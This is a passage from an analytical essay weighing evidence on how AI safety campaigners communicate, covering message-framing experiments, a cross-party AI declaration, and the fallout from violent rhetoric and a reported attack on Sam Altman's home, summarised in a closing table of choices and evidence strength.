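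Some creators reach people the AI safety community rarely meets. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived most of her adult life in London, talks about AI mainly through work and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, quite unlike the crowd at the San Francisco protest. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal by a climate communications specialist, suggests training clinicians, scientists, clergy and other trusted professionals to talk to sceptical adults. It found no organisation doing this for AI, and it predicts only modest effects.

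### Starting with jobs and children

Campaigners can also lead with harms that people already recognise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is the main evidence for this, though its method affects how the result should be interpreted. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 American respondents completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

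This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is, so a message about extinction could persuade many people and still rank last. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received sentence about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

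Another doubt comes from the paper's focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message can therefore win a comparison of this kind without leading anyone to write to a legislator.

Engagious tested scripts that began with concerns about jobs, children, privacy and data centres, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposals for regulation. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as a shutdown switch and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who only want those policies passed into law may therefore not need to persuade people about the risk of extinction. The sequence alone did not make catastrophe believable to participants; they also needed to hear the Hugging Face story.

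Critics such as Lennard complain instead that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and some in the UK. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

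Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, concern about whether AI could cause those harms rose slightly. In the second, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In every condition, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

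This is the best experimental evidence on these choices, and it is evidence against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one AI risk at a time. But participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away. Lennard's complaint is also partly about politicians and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether warnings about extinction affect what institutions fund, regulate and prioritize. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which concerns to address.

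The headlines in the experiments didn't come from people readers could judge, so the experiments can't show whether people who rank extinction above discrimination seem morally superior. AI ethics researchers took offence at that ranking, not only at the mention of extinction. A speaker can describe both dangers without saying that one matters less.

### An alliance across parties

In March 2026 a coalition tried to combine the two kinds of concern in one document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Hardin's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) says participants wrote it during several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

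The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. It also lists the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability. This is a small sign that people who work on AI's present harms and people who fear extinction are repairing relations.

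Members helped write the declaration, so it is harder to dismiss as the work of a closed circle than a letter that experts draft and others sign. But its breadth has drawbacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. The declaration's 34 principles are also hard to remember, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign had one demand and could put it on a ballot. Leicht would also expect politicians to pick the popular principles and leave out the ones about superintelligence.

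Allies also bring their own language. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by Ekō, a campaign group that endorsed the declaration, says billionaires are treating the world as a laboratory to make "the rich even more filthy rich". Such language turns the charge of elitism against AI companies, which may appeal to an audience on the left but would probably appeal less to the conservative and religious groups whose names are on the same declaration. Nobody appears to have measured whether the declaration changed opinions of AI or of the people who warn about it.

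### Violent language and the attack on Sam Altman's home

The Center for AI Safety lost a newly hired messenger, John Sherman, over his remark about burning down the AI labs. The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Transformer reports that Sherman has continued to describe AI in intense terms.

Yudkowsky's prediction is about what AI might do, whereas Sherman's remark was about what people might do to a building with employees inside. That difference matters more than how frightening each statement is. Sherman's remark was bound to sound like encouragement, even though he didn't intend it that way, and the Center could hardly have kept him as its public face. No survey shows whether the clips damaged public trust in AI safety or whether dismissing him protected it. Probably few people outside the field heard about the clips or the dismissal.

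Far more people heard about the attack of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

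Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry insiders who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for an attack on a house. OpenAI has an interest in making its critics look dangerous. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This suggests what the suspect may have read, but it doesn't show what caused the attack. More than 100,000 people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection to the suspect.

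Transformer argues that warnings of disaster don't reliably make people violent, since decades of climate campaigning have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. It suggests that an organised movement gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Both points are plausible, but climate change is slow, whereas some people who warn about AI say that everyone could die within a few years. Someone who believes that has less reason to wait for an election. A single attack can't show whether such claims push a few unstable people towards violence.

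The effect on the public is equally uncertain. Some social media users cheered the attacker, while people in AI safety quickly condemned him. Jokes on Instagram are a poor guide to what most Americans thought. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, extreme tactics usually reduced support for a movement's cause. The AI safety movement may be blamed for violence it opposed, so how quickly and clearly it condemns that violence probably matters. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but nobody has tested whether its statement reassured anyone.

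### The choices compared

The ratings in the last column are judgements about the evidence for each outcome, so a choice with weak evidence may still be a good one.

| Choice | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a scientist instead of a news outlet | Almost no difference to opinions about AI and the environment | Strong on that topic, indirect on catastrophe |
| Citing the heads of AI companies | Fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives | Weak: focus groups without published figures |
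| Describing a real incident | Made catastrophe more plausible | Weak: the script changed in other ways too |
| Publishing expert statements | Signatures and news coverage, but no pause and little change in searches or everyday worry | Moderate on attention, very weak on trust |
| Predicting extinction and taking questions | Newcomers raised their estimates of the risk | Weak: volunteers and no control group |
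| Paying video creators | Around 200 times the views of ControlAI's own channel | Strong on reach, none on trust |
| Leading with jobs and children | Beat existential risk in a direct comparison | Moderate on preference, none on later action |
| Publicising existential risk | Raised belief that AI could cause catastrophe, with no consistent loss of concern about present harms | Strong on immediate opinions, none on institutions |
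| Forming an alliance across parties | Unions, churches and campaigners endorsed one text | None on public opinion |
| Using violent language | Cost the Center for AI Safety a spokesman | None on public trust or on violence |
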